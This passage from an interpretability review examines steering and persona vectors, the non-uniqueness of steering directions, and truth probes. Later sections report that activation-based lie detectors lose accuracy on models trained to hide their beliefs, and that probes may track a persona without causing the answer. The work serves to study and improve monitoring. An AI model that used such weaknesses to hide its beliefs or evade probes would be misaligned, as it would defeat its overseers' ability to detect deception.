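Hewitt argues that a difference of averages is no more natural than a vector found by gradient descent. Vectors from gradient descent often steer better, and averages in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too. For example, if a model represents the days of the week on a circle, their average is the centre, which does not represent any day. Hewitt challenges anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely, and allows that a good definition may exist.

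The evidence from persona vectors on intensity is fairly reassuring. When Blas and colleagues steered 13 models, the steered trait usually changed steadily with steering strength. This may be because a persona vector is the difference between the averages for two kinds of text that the model actually produces. At α = 1, the push is as large as the distance between those averages, so the result may not be too unusual. At α = 2.5, which several studies use, the push is much larger than that distance, and good behaviour at low strengths is a less reliable guide to what will happen.

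Adding trait vectors together is less reliable. When Zeng and colleagues steered toward two traits at once, both scores often collapsed. But Fritz (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, found that models also often performed worse when prompts asked for two qualities at once, such as humour and persuasiveness, even though the two should be separable. Some combinations may therefore just be hard to write, whatever the method.

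Hewitt's second result is more worrying than a collapse because the sum produces a new behaviour, which a study that scores only the two intended traits would miss. Researchers could test whether this happens with difference-of-means vectors by steering with pairs of persona vectors at several strengths and scoring dozens of other behaviours.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A second problem would remain even if a model's response to steering were perfectly linear. Venkatesh and Kurapath set out to prove that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector for a trait. They start from an approximation for small pushes:

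change in output ≈ α J v

J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. They make three assumptions:

- The network is smooth enough for this approximation.
- The prompts are varied enough to bring out different personas.
- Steering has at least some effect on the output.

If a direction v₀ has no effect, so that J v₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = J v. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many different vectors have the same effect as v. The directions with no effect form the null space of J.

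In two dimensions, suppose the only output is a malice score of 2x + y. Moving along (1, −2) leaves the score unchanged, so these vectors are equivalent:

| Vector | Change in malice score | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | 0.71 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 4) | 2 | −0.24 |

A researcher who measured only malice would have no reason to prefer one of them, although two are perpendicular.

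But J depends on the prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt the malice score is x + y. The four vectors change this score by 1, 0, 2 and 3, and (1, 0) is the only vector that changes the score by 2 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second.

The proof therefore needs a direction that has no effect for any prompt, and the three assumptions do not guarantee that one exists. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the null space as if it were the same for every prompt, but a shared null space is less likely when the prompts are more varied. Their evidence for one is the dimension counts above, which show where activations vary rather than which directions have no effect on later layers. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions with little variation are the ones with no effect.

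The argument makes plausible the weaker claim that many different vectors will steer a trait about equally well if many directions have little effect on it across most prompts.

### Testing for equivalent vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this with five traits, including formality, politeness and agreeableness. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to each steering vector and compared the trait scores. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, Cohen's d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible.

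This supports the weaker claim, but it does not show that the model's outputs stayed the same. A random direction is usually almost unrelated to formality, so adding it should hardly change a formality score, even if it changes the text in other ways. Adding a vector of length 1 is also a small change if the original vector is much longer.

They compared the raw scores for the next token and found that the outputs did change. For formality in Qwen, adding the steering vector moved these scores by a distance of 43.7. Then adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. A vector in the null space would not have moved them.

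The researchers emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random vector changed the scores even more than adding a perpendicular vector did. In Qwen, the addition caused 67% to 73% as much change as the replacement, which is close to the 71% or so expected from geometry alone. If the steering vector v and the added vector w are perpendicular and have length 1, the distance from v to v + w is 1, the distance from v to a random vector of length 1 is about √2, and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. In Llama, the addition caused 47% to 68% as much change as the replacement, somewhat less than expected from geometry.

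In some tests, adding perpendicular vectors also affected the traits. For truthfulness and agreeableness, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 on prompts like those used for extraction. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers for these traits. But Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, so more variance should make it smaller.

They also compared difference-of-means vectors with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either vector had similar effects on trait scores. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, with a d of 0.19. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Reversing it would make that cosine 0.54 and, if steering is roughly linear, reverse the effect. Two vectors can also have similar effects because neither changes the trait score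 much, so interpreting the result requires comparisons with the reversed vector and with no steering.

Better evidence comes from vectors that clearly change a model's behavior. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy with persona vectors almost perpendicular to a purpose-built sycophancy vector. When a neuron in an MLP layer is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector, called its output vector, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models about as well with the output vectors of single neurons as with trained methods.

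Neurons could also reduce the ambiguity, because the network fixes their vectors, whereas a difference of averages depends on the prompts researchers choose. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Neurons give researchers a common set of directions, but researchers would still have to decide which neurons belong to a trait such as malice.

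### Directions that a model does not rely on

A direction can also predict what a model will do without helping to cause it. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this with truth probes, which are linear classifiers that predict from an activation whether the model represents a statement as true. Developers hope to use these probes to detect lies.

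Ghosh asked models from four families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, to take on the persona of a European scholar in 1500. With the persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The probes' readings also shifted toward "true". Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. It should have restored most of the original answers if the persona changed them by changing what the probes measure.

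The probe might have been in the wrong place, so Ghosh also trained one at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used fine-tuning instead of the prompt. Ghosh studied only linear probes, and is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism.

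A probe can predict a model's answers from a variable the model doesn't use to produce them. Suppose that in a toy model, the persona sets both x and y to 1, and the model answers "true" whenever y is above 0.5. A probe that reads x predicts every answer, but setting x to 0 doesn't change any of them.

Removing a direction can also have little effect even when the model uses it. Suppose the model answers "true" whenever x + y is above 0.5. If y is 1, setting x to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the answer is still "true" even though the model uses x. The small effects in Ghosh's experiment therefore show that the truth directions are not necessary for most of the changed answers, but they do not show that the model doesn't use those directions.

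Adding the direction is a useful second test. It has no effect in the first toy model. In the second, raising x alone from 0 to 1 would change the answer to "true". In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to steer 16 models away from hidden behaviours with a probe direction, but it worked no better than random directions.

Other evidence conflicts with Ghosh's on whether the probes follow a persona at all. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also applied truth probes to models playing historical figures such as Aristotle, and compared falsehoods the character would have believed with other falsehoods on the same topics. According to Beckmann and Butlin, convincing roles left the representation of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement.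 If a persona prompt somewhat raises the probe's truth score for every statement, the shift will appear in a comparison with the unprompted model but mostly cancel between two sets of falsehoods.

### When the direction depends on the persona

The direction for a trait may change with the character a model plays. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) extracts trait vectors again after prompting the model to adopt a persona, and finds that the vector for assertiveness, for example, depends on the persona. These differences are associated with differences in how well the vectors work for steering and detection, so a vector extracted from the default assistant may become less reliable as the model moves away from that persona.

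A direction can stay useful even when the content that produces a high reading changes. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study of a direction for how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the reading was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but with a malicious persona it was high for phishing. The direction tracked the current character's preferences, so a high reading was not a reliable sign that the task was harmless.

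### Practical claims that survive

Researchers can steer a model with a vector at a particular strength and measure whether the model becomes less sycophantic. If it does, that finding holds even if the vector is not unique. Hewitt's experiments give reason not to assume that the effect extends to other strengths or combinations.

A persona vector can help monitor a trait without causing it, just as a falling barometer warns of a storm without causing one. However, the correlation may disappear when the model changes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) evaluated lie detectors on prompted lies in 31 models and found that the detectors worked better in more capable models. But all the detectors that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate on models trained to hide their beliefs. A persona vector that detects malice in prompted replies could fail in the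 same way on a model that has learned malice through training.

A vector that passes a steering test must be tested separately for monitoring. In the two-dimensional example, adding (1, 0) or (0, 2) to an activation has the same effect on malice. When used as monitors, however, the first measures x and the second measures y, and these may be unrelated. Activation capping needs a vector that works for both steering and monitoring, because it uses the projection to decide when to push and then pushes along the same direction.

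Spillover measurements also remain valid, but they describe the vector rather than the trait. Two vectors that raise malice equally could have opposite effects on sycophancy. To claim that malice itself increases sycophancy, researchers would need to find the same side effect with several malice vectors extracted by different methods.

Cosine similarity is the measure most vulnerable to vector components that don't affect behaviour. Suppose the vectors for two traits are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate has no effect on behaviour. Adding (0, 0, 2) to both raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8 without changing what either vector does, much as a shared baseline can make unrelated traits look similar. A cosine between two difference-of-means vectors still describes the activations behind two sets of replies, but a steering test is needed to show whether it reflects anything about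 behaviour. Bhandari and colleagues ran such a test by removing the overlap.
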